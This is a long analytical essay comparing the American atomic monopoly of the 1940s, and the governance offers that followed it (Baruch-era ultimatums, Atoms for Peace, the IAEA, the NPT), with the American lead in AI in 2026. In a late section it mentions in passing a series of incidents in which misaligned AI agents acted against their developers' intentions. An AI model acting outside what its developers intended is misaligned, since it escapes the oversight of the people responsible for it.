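
Some people thought the United States was using its monopoly too timidly. They argued that if the Soviet Union would not accept control, the Americans should compel it to while they still could. This meant threatening a preventive war, one begun to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have.

The best-known advocate of threatening the Soviet Union with war was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. In the magazine *Cavalcade* in October 1945, Russell proposed that the United States form a confederation to control atomic weapons and invite the Soviet Union to join. If Moscow refused after having time to consider, he thought war would be justified and a pretext easy to find. By the winter of 1947–48, he wanted an alliance strong enough to tell the Soviet Union to join or face war, and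 he expected the Soviets to give in.

Russell sounded less hopeful in May 1948, when he wrote privately to Walter Marseille, an American who also favoured compelling Moscow to accept inspection. He predicted that Soviet armies would overrun western Europe and that the damage might last for centuries, but wrote, "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while." That November, newspapers reported a talk he gave at Westminster School as a call to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Russell protested that he had not urged immediate war, only a readiness to use force, made unmistakably clear to the Soviet government.

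Russell himself caused much of the dispute about what he had advocated. In 1953 he said Communists had invented the story that he had supported preventive war. When the BBC interviewer John Freeman asked him about it in 1959, he said it was "entirely true". He explained that he had thought the Baruch Plan very generous, had wanted to put great pressure on the Soviet Union to accept it, and had hoped the threat of war would be enough. The philosopher Ray Perkins has defended him by arguing that he recommended a conditional threat of war rather than war itself. Douglas Lackey has replied that this does not clear him.

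Lackey's argument is stronger, although Perkins is right about most of the public statements. Someone who issues an ultimatum hoping for surrender has a different aim from someone who wants to attack. But Russell conceded to Freeman that you can't make such a threat unless you are prepared to have your bluff called, and his letter to Marseille shows that he had considered and accepted that outcome.

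James Burnham, an American philosopher and former Trotskyist, made a less conditional case in *The Struggle for the World* (1947). He argued that a third world war had in effect already begun, and that civilisation could survive atomic weapons only if one power monopolised them. Since he thought the only candidates were the United States and the Soviet Union, he wanted the United States to build a world order under its own leadership, by force where necessary. Unlike Russell, who wanted the monopoly to end in a world government, Burnham wanted it to become permanent, so an agreement like Baruch's would have been at best a step towards that.

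In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military writer George Fielding Eliot proposed that the United States present the Baruch Plan as an ultimatum, an approach closer to ordinary diplomacy. His version shows most clearly how force would have changed the offer, because even if the plan's terms had stayed the same, a country that refused them would have been choosing war.

### The case for a war now

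Even someone with no hatred of communism could accept the strongest argument for an ultimatum. If two hostile countries were going to have large atomic arsenals, they would probably use them one day, in a war that might kill hundreds of millions. A war in the late 1940s, with atomic bombs on only one side, would kill far fewer and might end the danger for good. A government that cared equally about everyone, including people not yet born, would therefore be willing to fight the smaller war, though the threat alone might succeed.

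A little algebra shows what this argument needs. Let q be the chance of a large atomic war later if nobody acts, and D the number of people it would kill. Let r be the chance that the Soviet Union rejects the ultimatum, and d the number who would die in the war that follows. Let s be the chance that the ultimatum, whether obeyed or enforced, removes the danger permanently. Expected deaths are qD without an ultimatum and rd + (1 − s)qD with one, so the ultimatum saves lives on average only if

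rd < sqD

Suppose that d is 10 million, D is 200 million and r is 80 per cent. The left side is then 8 million. If q and s are both 50 per cent, the right side is 50 million and the ultimatum looks justified. If q is 10 per cent and s is 20 per cent, the right side is 4 million and the ultimatum causes more deaths than it prevents. These numbers are invented, but they show that judging the ultimatum requires some confidence about q and s as well as an estimate of the size of a future war.

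Burnham and, at times, Russell wrote as though q were close to 1. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought an atomic war, so it was not inevitable. The risk may still have been large, because even with a one-in-three chance of war, peace would have been the more likely result. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, compares the two sides' forces to coiled springs that tightened in each crisis, and thinks we were lucky that the Cuban missile crisis did not come later, when both arsenals were mature. A defender of Russell can also make D much larger than 200 million, since hydrogen bombs were coming. The argument can therefore survive without the premise that war was inevitable.

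Its feasibility is much more doubtful. In 1946 and 1947 the United States had between 9 and 13 bombs. In May 1949, when it had somewhere between 50 and 170, the *Harmon Report* (1949), a military study, estimated that an atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people and cause 4 million other casualties, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The report also predicted that Soviet armies would still be able to advance into western Europe. Three months later the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, so the monopoly was nearly over by the time the United States had an arsenal that could do serious damage.

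Even after a victory, making s high would have required keeping the Soviet Union from building bombs for as long as anyone knew how, which meant occupying or policing the largest country in the world. A Soviet government that accepted an ultimatum would have had strong reason to cheat later. The same lack of intelligence that made inspection necessary would also have made it hard for American bombers to find their targets.

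Russell's hope that Moscow would give way is worth taking seriously, because a successful threat would have killed nobody. Stalin was cautious and did not want to fight the United States. But by several historians' accounts he did not greatly fear the bomb, and giving in would have meant opening his country to foreigners under threat. The United States also had so few bombs that the ultimatum might have been a bluff, and its public supporters might not have known this because the size of the arsenal was secret.

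An attack would also have lacked the consent of the people it harmed. The Soviet citizens who would have died had not chosen Stalin or his policy, and nobody proposed to ask the West Europeans who would have borne the invasion that Russell predicted. Russell could answer, correctly, that the victims of a later war would not have consented to the arms race either, so lack of consent can't decide the question alone. But it does affect how sure a government should be before it acts. The deaths from an attack would have been certain and deliberate, while the lives it was meant to save depended on guesses about decades of politics. Under Pettit's definition, a control agreement signed under threat of atomic attack would also clearly have been domination, whatever its terms.

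### Why Washington did not act

Preventive war had supporters inside the government as well. The Joint Chiefs of Staff appointed a board, chaired by the physicist Karl Compton, to evaluate the Bikini tests. In 1947 the board recommended that Congress empower the president to wage preventive war against countries that were acquiring atomic weapons. Some members wanted to publish a shortened version of the report, but the State and Defense Departments kept it secret until 1975. The National Security Archive explains that revealing the argument for preventive war was diplomatically impossible, so the secrecy is little evidence that officials thought the recommendation was wrong.

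Several things other than conscience held the government back. The country had just fought a world war, and voters wanted their soldiers home. Hancock had doubted that Americans would fight over a broken atomic treaty, and they were even less likely to fight a former ally for declining to sign one. The few officials who knew the size of the stockpile knew it could not defeat the Soviet Union.

Overconfidence in the monopoly made American officials reluctant to bargain, but it probably also made them less tempted to attack. Groves wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* in 1948 that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry, skill and scientists to come "even close to duplicating" the American achievement. Someone who believed this had no reason to start a war to protect the monopoly. A more accurate forecast in 1946 could therefore have strengthened Russell's case as easily as Stimson's.

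Moral objections are harder to measure because every government claims them. Truman said in a September 1950 broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, not of free countries. He had just disowned a speech by his Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, that called for a war to compel cooperation for peace. Truman may have believed what he said, but he also needed to reassure frightened allies.

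The years after 1949 offer a partial test of whether weariness, weakness and overconfidence were all that had kept the United States from attacking the Soviet Union. If they were, pressure for an attack should have prevailed once they faded. The Soviet bomb had ended the overconfidence, and Americans were willing enough to fight again that they went to war in Korea. The official American stockpile reached 299 bombs in 1950 and 1,169 in 1953, while the Soviet Union had far fewer and could barely reach the United States with them. Yet Truman refused to attack, and so did Eisenhower after him. Part of the reason was fear for western Europe, which Soviet forces could still invade and now bomb. Moral repugnance probably explains some of the rest, but it was not the only restraint in 1946, when the United States could not have won such a war quickly and most of its leaders saw no need to hurry.

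## Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty: offers made after the monopoly ended

The United States no longer had an atomic monopoly when Dwight Eisenhower addressed the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The Soviet Union had been testing atomic weapons for four years, and that August it had exploded what the Americans believed was a hydrogen bomb. In the speech, *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) said that knowledge of atomic weapons would eventually spread to other countries, possibly to all of them, and that even a vast superiority in numbers could not protect a country from terrible damage in a surprise attack. He offered much less than Baruch had. Most governments accepted his offer, as most later accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

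### A pool of atomic material

Eisenhower proposed that the countries with atomic stockpiles each give some uranium and fissile material to an international agency under the United Nations. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for medicine, agriculture and electricity. He admitted that the first contributions would be small, but said that governments could begin without the irritation and suspicion that any attempt at world-wide inspection would cause.

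Fischer, who worked for the agency from its earliest days and later wrote its history, says American officials had given up on anything larger because by 1953 they thought it was too late to verify that neither country had hidden a stock of bombs or fissile material. A panel under Robert Oppenheimer feared that the Soviet Union might soon be able to destroy 100 key urban and industrial targets in the United States. It recommended telling the public the facts and limiting both sides' arsenals and bomber fleets, so that neither need fear a knockout blow. The first drafts of a speech on these lines were so bleak that Eisenhower's staff wanted to include something hopeful, and they used the pool for this. American companies also worried about losing reactor sales to Britain and Canada.

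The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had wanted an international body to own every uranium mine and dangerous plant. Eisenhower's agency would own only what governments chose to give it, and governments would keep running their own atomic industries. He still hoped it would lead to disarmament. Fischer writes in *Looking back* that the main purpose was to draw down both sides' stockpiles until neither had enough for a surprise knockout blow, and in time to monitor a freeze on making new fissile material.

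The plan put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage. Suppose the United States had enough material for 1,000 bombs and the Soviet Union had enough for 100, roughly the ratio at the time. If the Americans gave up 60 bombs' worth and the Soviets 20, the Americans would have contributed three times as much, but their lead would have grown from 10 to 1 to almost 12 to 1. The United States would have had to contribute ten times as much as the Soviet Union to keep the ratio from worsening for Moscow. Two days after the speech, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could afford to give two or three times what the Russians gave and still improve its relative position.

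### Answering the Soviet objections

The Soviet government rejected the proposed atomic pool in a note of 27 April 1954 and in the newspaper Pravda a month later. According to the CIA's summary, *Pravda Article on Atomic Pool Proposal*, the newspaper argued that the plan covered too little material and would intensify the arms race, and that governments had to outlaw atomic weapons first. Soviet diplomats also pointed out that power reactors make plutonium, so spreading reactors would spread the means of making bombs.

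The United States responded to the demand for a ban by no longer presenting the agency as disarmament. On 1 May 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told Molotov in a note that the proposal was not intended to control atomic weapons. This abandoned the most ambitious part of Eisenhower's idea, but the two sides could now set up an agency without first settling the argument of 1946.

The objection about plutonium was harder to answer, and it led to safeguards, the accounts and inspections meant to reveal whether a country has diverted material to weapons. American and Soviet experts discussed the problem in Geneva in August 1955. In one set of proposals, *Report for Atomic Energy Commission* suggested that countries disclose everything covered by their agreements with the agency, keep accounts of material at each step, and admit inspectors. It also suggested adding radioactive tracers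 to make the material easier to follow, and limiting most power reactors to uranium enriched to 5 per cent. The enrichment limit revived the sounder half of the 1946 idea of denatured fuel.

Washington also made it unattractive for Moscow to stay out. It drafted a statute with seven friendly governments, and in December 1954 the General Assembly unanimously endorsed the proposed agency. If the Soviet Union refused to join, the United States would lead the spread of atomic power without it. Soviet diplomats entered the negotiations, asked for closer ties between the agency and the United Nations, and supported India and other developing countries in objecting to safeguards that would fall mainly on countries needing help. Twelve governments, including those of the Soviet Union and India, revised the draft in early 1956. Eighty-one countries adopted the statute on 23 October 1956 (Goldschmidt,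 1977, *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency*), and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into being in July 1957.

The statute avoided the quarrel over the veto. The agency's board could find by majority vote that a country had broken its safeguards agreement, cut off assistance, and ask for materials back. Any heavier penalty was left to the Security Council, where the veto still applied. Baruch would have thought this too weak, but it resembled what his critics had recommended.

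The agreement was also easy for the superpowers to sign. Safeguards covered only projects that the agency assisted or that governments volunteered, so neither Washington nor Moscow had to admit inspectors or give up weapons. By 1957, Fischer writes, none of the agency's four intended tasks was likely to be achieved soon. The arsenals were growing. Uranium had become plentiful, so few countries would have wanted the agency's stock if it had existed. The agency had no safeguards system, and a United Nations conference in 1955 had already released most of the technical secrets it was supposed to share. The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway.

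Atomic technology spread faster than international inspection. Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954, and the United States was soon cooperating with dozens of countries. Canada supplied India with a reactor in the 1950s on a promise of peaceful use, without international inspection. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from that reactor, which showed that the Soviet objection about reactors had been right.

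### The bargain of 1968

American and Soviet views on safeguards began to converge in 1963. Both governments expected more countries to build bombs, and China did so in 1964. Moscow especially feared a West German bomb. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a tacit partnership between the superpowers to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, with serious negotiations starting in Geneva in 1965. Governments began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in July 1968, and it came into force in 1970.

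| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| I | Armed states must not give atomic weapons to anyone or help unarmed states to make them |
| II | Unarmed states must not make or acquire them |
| III | Unarmed states must accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material |
| IV | All parties may use atomic energy peacefully, and those able to help others should do so |
| VI | All parties must negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament |
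| IX | An armed state is one that exploded a device before 1 January 1967 |
| X | A party may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests |

The cut-off date in Article IX limited the treaty's nuclear-weapon states to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The table below covers the three offers of this period, using the same five questions as for the plans of the 1940s.

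| | Eisenhower's proposal, 1953 | IAEA statute, 1957 | NPT, 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the armed states give up | Some fissile material, little at first | Only what they choose to supply | No bombs; the freedom to pass them on |
| What others reveal | Not specified | Projects that the agency assists | All their peaceful nuclear material |
| Who decides | Left to private talks | The agency's board by majority; the Security Council, with the veto, on heavier penalties | The same bodies |
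| What others gain | Material and expertise | Material and expertise | Peaceful technology, neighbours without bombs, and a promise of disarmament |
| If it breaks down | The armed states keep most of their arsenals | The agency can ask for its materials back | The armed states keep their bombs; the others start without any |

### How far governments have kept their promises

States without atomic weapons have kept their side of the treaty well. Nine countries have atomic weapons in 2026. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined in 1991. Fischer estimated in the 1990s that 40 to 50 countries had the technical ability to make a simple device, so dozens of governments have refrained from building weapons they could make. He thought their reasons were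 mainly political, and some of them relied on an ally's bombs, so the treaty is not the only cause of their restraint.

Inspection has worked less well. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. Countries later agreed to stronger inspection powers, but these apply only in countries that accept an extra protocol.

The record on sharing peaceful nuclear technology is mixed. Many countries received research reactors, medical isotopes and training, and about thirty generate nuclear power. But the countries that sell nuclear equipment have been reluctant to supply plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, because these bring a buyer close to being able to build a bomb.

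Disarmament is the promise furthest from being kept. The world's arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to around 12,000, more because the Cold War ended than because of Article VI. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, has expired without a successor. An American estimate in Arms Control Today puts China's arsenal in the low 600s, and China has been adding missile silos.

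The treaty's 191 parties met in New York in April and May 2026 to review it. This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed text, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the failure mainly to a dispute between the United States and Iran. American diplomats insisted on a sentence ruling out an Iranian bomb, while Iran refused to be singled out and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites.

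Each side could accuse the other of breaking the bargain. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the American delegate said Iran had enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose. But two countries with atomic weapons had bombed a country that had none, hitting sites under international inspection, and other governments could reasonably ask how much protection membership offered.

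In November 2026, members of Iran's parliament debated leaving the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The chairman of its national security committee said parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the country's leaders decided to leave (Parlamentskaya Gazeta, *Fars*, 2026). Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, judges that governments still support the treaty strongly in words but have done little to follow through.

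### Whether agreement depended on mutual vulnerability

An obvious explanation for why the 1946 proposals failed and the NPT succeeded in 1968 is that the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and found it in their mutual interest to limit the spread of the bomb. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only under these conditions.

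The dates give this some support. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed both governments how close they were to catastrophe, and they moved closer on safeguards the next year. They did not need equal forces to do so, since the United States still had about three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1968. If the argument is right, they moved closer because both were vulnerable, and a country can be vulnerable to an arsenal much smaller than its own.

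The IAEA fits this explanation less well, because governments founded it when the United States had roughly eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union and Soviet missiles could not yet reach American cities. Boudreaux and colleagues could reply that the agency required so little of the superpowers that they needed no special reason to accept it. That is probably true, but similarly modest demands might also explain why they accepted the NPT.

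A Soviet proposal from June 1947 offers a better test. Fischer observes that its system of reports and inspections was similar to the one governments later accepted in the NPT, with the important difference that it would have covered the United States and the Soviet Union. The Americans rejected it as inadequate, but twenty years later they considered similar inspections adequate for Sweden and Japan. Despite their mutual vulnerability, the superpowers were still unwilling to open their own weapons plants to foreigners, and the NPT did not require them to.

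The claim better explains the agreements of 1972, when the superpowers first limited their own long-range missiles and also restricted missile defences, which left each side exposed to retaliation. But by then both had satellites that could count missile silos without an inspector on the ground, and Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict an agreement for that reason alone. Stalin had also died in March 1953, before any of the successful offers. Vulnerability, satellites and new leaders all came between the failure and the successes, and we cannot tell from one history which of them was essential.

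Mutual vulnerability has not been enough to sustain cooperation. The United States, Russia and China can all devastate one another in 2026, yet according to a Quincy Institute brief, their cooperation on atomic weapons has broken down, partly because three rivals now compete instead of two.

It seems safer to claim only that the Soviet Union would not help limit the spread of atomic weapons while that meant going without them itself, and that once it had an arsenal, it shared the American interest in keeping other countries from getting one. On this account, the Soviet bomb mattered because it changed Moscow's interests, and the fear of destruction was a further reason to agree.

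### A privilege for those who already had bombs

If that is right, it strengthens the main complaint against the treaty, that it turned a temporary lead into a permanent legal status. India refused to sign partly because the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbade them to everyone else. Those five don't have to accept the inspections required of other members, and each can veto amendments under Article VIII. Article VI sets no deadline for them to disarm, while Article II's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons bound every other member from the day it joined.

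Unarmed states originally had some leverage, because the treaty was due to run for 25 years and they could have let it lapse. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for further commitments on disarmament. An early draft at the 2026 conference included the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession. According to the United Nations account, the final draft dropped this principle, along with criticism of countries for expanding their arsenals and references to halting the production of fissile material. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five armed states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments, and this strongly supports the complaint.

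There is a good reply, though it defends the treaty better than it defends the five nuclear states. Without the treaty, the five would still have had their arsenals, and an unarmed state might also have had to worry about its neighbours. Argentina gains far more from Brazil's having no bomb than it would from a small reduction in the American stockpile. Much of what unarmed states get from the treaty is one another's promise not to build bombs, and they would lose that if they broke up the treaty to punish the armed states.

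But a bargain can benefit everyone and still be unfair, because people often accept poor terms when the alternative is worse. Under Pettit's test, unarmed states would still count as dominated, since the treaty gives them no means of making an armed state disarm or stop threatening them. Their right to leave is a weak check, because a country that uses it is likely to alarm its neighbours and may invite an attack. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, told reporters after the 2026 conference that armed states were wrong to assume they could neglect their own obligations and others would still keep theirs.

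Treaties among technological leaders are likely to divide members from outsiders, whatever the technology. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz notes that AI proposals built around a club of advanced states, some of them modelled on Atoms for Peace, risk the same division.

### Waiting for parity or offering reassurance early

A possessor might conclude that it should wait. Its rival will refuse to accept an inferior position, its own voters will refuse to give up a lead, and both problems will ease once the rival catches up. Waiting also requires no sacrifice from its citizens at first. Kennan's view of government would permit it, and this is roughly what happened after 1946.

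By the time the superpowers were readier to negotiate, the best agreement was no longer available, because the abolition of their weapons had become harder to verify. In 1946 the world's stock of fissile material was small and almost all of it had come from two American sites, so auditors could have compared production records with what was in the vaults. By 1953, with two large programmes running in secret, American officials no longer believed that anyone could do this reliably. Inspectors checked South Africa's account in the 1990s, but South Africa had made only six bombs and opened its records to them.

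After the American monopoly ended, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated mostly about other countries. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacks a ready substitute. The NPT fits this pattern, because the major powers kept their nuclear weapons. A state that waits for parity before negotiating should therefore expect, at best, to share its privilege with its strongest rival, while everyone bears the risks of the years in between.

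The alternative is to supply early some of the reassurance that parity provided later. Under parity, the Soviet Union could retaliate against an American attack, so revealing information to foreigners was less likely to lead to one. A state with a monopoly can't give its rival the power to retaliate without arming it, but it can make its own surprise attack harder by capping the number of its weapons or storing their parts separately under foreign observation. Oppenheimer's panel recommended limits for this purpose in January 1953, when the United States already had hundreds of bombs. A cap would have reassured the Soviet Union much more in 1946, when the United States had nine.

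Such a cap would not have made Stalin admit inspectors, and it would have left the United States with less to counter the Red Army. The American government also had reason to fear that the Soviet Union would accept the restraint and continue its own programme in secret. These are reasons to make the cap temporary and renew it, say every six months, only if the other side responds. They apply less strongly to record-keeping. The United States could have had foreign auditors seal a copy of its production records in 1946, to be opened only if a treaty came into force. This would have revealed no designs, and no production figures at the time, and would have preserved the possibility of checking disarmament later, whichever government was then ready to agree to it.

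## How far the American lead in AI in 2026 resembles the atomic monopoly

American companies had the strongest AI models in December 2026, and the best models that anyone could download were Chinese and a few months behind. The United States was much further ahead in compute, the computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI systems.

### The size of the lead

Some developers publish a model's trained weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download and run. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) calls these open-weight models. Closed models run only on computers that their owners control. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used scores from a common index to find when a publicly released closed model had first matched each open one.

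On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows daily until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates are a little longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, judging by the length of the tasks they can complete. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts Chinese laboratories six to nine months behind American ones. The difference may come from unreleased models, which Raschka's method leaves out. By any of these estimates, Chinese models are close enough to compete. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier,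 Kan and colleagues judged that two of them could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's fortune.

The gap in compute is much wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite photographs to study one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how many chips it could hold from how much heat its cooling equipment could remove. The site's capacity came to the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much. The Chinese figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000, so the ratio could be from 8 to 31.

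Wang estimates that the United States as a whole has an advantage of about seven to one over China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates nine to one. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030, largely because of American export controls. The American government could therefore shrink the gap by changing its rules. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029.

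The United States leads in AI in 2026 but does not have sole possession of it. Chinese companies can train models close to the best and give them away, whereas the Soviet Union had no bombs in 1946. The American position looks more like that of the early 1950s, when the United States had hundreds of bombs and the Soviet Union had far fewer.

### How the lead could become a monopoly

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well 13 of its models, after pretraining (the first and most general stage of training), predicted unseen text from the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the figures for METR, which tests AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that the error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times faster.

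A rival can therefore stay the same number of months behind while its models fall much further behind in what they have learned. If the rival follows the same curve three months behind, it trails by three months of progress at the new pace, or 0.156 × 3/12 = 0.039, which would have taken 21 months at the old pace.

The speed-up may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Broader indexes of ability do not show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish account of a later METR note. A sevenfold change in this one measure does not imply a sevenfold change in what models can do.

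A lasting monopoly would more probably come from AI systems that do AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study that estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was contributing to the research. The uncertainty range for this speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times.

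Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which better models supply more research labour, which speeds up research and produces still better models. If each round of improvement leads to a larger one, progress could accelerate until it reaches superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Davidson thinks the METR study makes this moderately more likely but far from inevitable, because researchers may run short of compute for experiments. A country with nine times its rival's compute would run short later, and Parrack expects its compute advantage to give it more AI researchers as models improve.

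If AI's help with research let a company three months ahead progress at twice its rival's pace for a year, the rival would then need 15 months to reach the same point. But a rival only three months behind would soon have models that gave it similar help. The lead could become a monopoly only if extra compute mattered so much that the rival could not make good use of that help.

Raschka's figures show no sign of this among public models. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the frontier when it appeared in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. But OpenAI has had an unreleased model well ahead of anything it sells, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A foreign government that judged the American lead by products on sale could therefore underestimate it. OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training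 methods could come as early as 2027, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

### Differences that affect what a leader owes

Zaidi and Dafoe listed seven ways AI differs from early atomic technology. Most of them recur in the 43 studies that Hatz reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Several of these differences affect what a leading state could owe other countries or give them.

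The American government is limited in what it can offer because private companies own the leading AI models. In 1946 it owned its bombs and could have handed them over. The government can still regulate training, restrict chip exports and make companies open their records, and it bears some responsibility for dangers that it could prevent but chooses to allow. The companies also have duties. When OpenAI published its measurements, its chief scientist acknowledged that they would show competitors where the company stood. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's measurements in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. By contrast, the American government in 1946 kept the number of its bombs secret even from its own war planners.

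AI is already a large civilian industry, whereas atomic power in 1946 was still only a hope. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report could separate making plutonium, which it reserved for the Authority, from using tracers in hospitals, which it left to everyone. Much of AI can't be separated this way, because the same chips and often the same model serve both harmless and dangerous purposes. Halting bomb production would not have deprived foreign hospitals of anything, but halting AI development might delay medicines as well as weapons, so a government needs stronger reasons to do it.

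Software is also easy to copy. A company that gives a model to an international body still has the model, whereas the United States would no longer have had a bomb it gave to the Authority. The company therefore loses less by sharing, but it would find it much harder to prove that it had given the model up. Hatz, citing Sastry and colleagues, reports that publishing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel, since anyone who has downloaded them can keep them. Chips are a closer match for the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, because they are physical and few companies can make the best ones.

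Zaidi and Dafoe thought that atomic developments were easier to verify from outside than AI developments, and cited nuclear tests and missile deployments. That was true later in the Cold War, but in 1946 American officials had no satellites and knew very little about Soviet plants. Cottier and Bye could estimate the size of a large computing site in China from commercially available photographs, but not what its computers were working on. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know this either unless it makes sellers identify their customers.

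Testing the models themselves is no easier. As Kaplan points out, a limit on pretraining error would not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining error, yet Lorica gives their overall capability scores as 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think such a limit would do some good but that developers could game it (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). Researchers at METR have also found that abilities relevant to AI research and development are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

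In one of the more hopeful studies in Hatz's review, Baker argues that verification could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips. Until verification is manageable, a government has much the same reason as Truman to keep its lead rather than rely on trust.

Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is. In 1946 everyone could see what the atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima. The accident risks of AI, Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021, could seem subtle, dependent on theory or even fantastic. They are easier to see in 2026, after what Parrack describes as a series of incidents involving misaligned AI agents, which acted in ways their developers had not intended, but AI has not destroyed a city. A leading state may reasonably sacrifice less to guard against a less certain danger. It can't use the uncertainty as a reason to keep quiet, because its own companies hold much of the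 evidence that would reduce that uncertainty.

The last difference is that more atomic weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious point at which more capable AI stops bringing an advantage. The Soviet Union changed its position in the world with one test in 1949, but a country that is behind in AI may have no equivalent moment. A leader that waits for parity before negotiating could therefore wait indefinitely.

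Their list leaves out that China, unlike the Soviet Union in 1946, can answer an atomic attack with atomic weapons of its own, which makes the American lead less alarming. An American lead in AI would leave China as exposed as the Soviet Union was only if AI could disable China's atomic forces or give the United States some other decisive power over China.

The two cases differ in many ways, but Hatz argues that comparisons can be useful without close likeness. They supply concepts such as deterrence, show mistakes to avoid, such as Baruch's, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. On this view even a mismatch is informative, because it is useful to learn that inspectors modelled on the IAEA's could not monitor software.

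The defence is mostly right, though the evidence for it is weaker than 43 studies might suggest. Hatz included only works that drew on nuclear history to give advice about AI, so writers who saw no point in doing so would seldom have been included. A warning from nuclear history also applies to AI only if the two cases are alike in some way. Baruch's terms failed partly because they exposed one side's secrets before the other side disarmed, which matters for AI only if an AI agreement would also require one side to give something up before the other did. Likewise, a duty that held in 1946 holds now if the conditions that created it still exist.

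### Which duties survive without a monopoly

| Duty | What creates it | Without a monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Exposing others to danger | Survives in full, for every country whose AI endangers others |
| Keeping faith with partners | A promise | Survives in full, whoever leads |
| Disclosure | A danger that outsiders cannot assess for themselves | Survives, mainly for unreleased models |
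| Sharing the benefits | The capacity to help people who lack it | Needs a large lead, which the United States has in compute |
| Joint control | Unchecked power over others | Becomes a duty to seek control together with rivals |

A state with a decisive technology has a duty of restraint even if other states have it too, just as a driver owes care to pedestrians however many other cars are on the road. But when only the United States had atomic bombs, its restraint was enough to protect everyone from atomic attack, whereas American restraint in 2026 protects people only from American AI systems.

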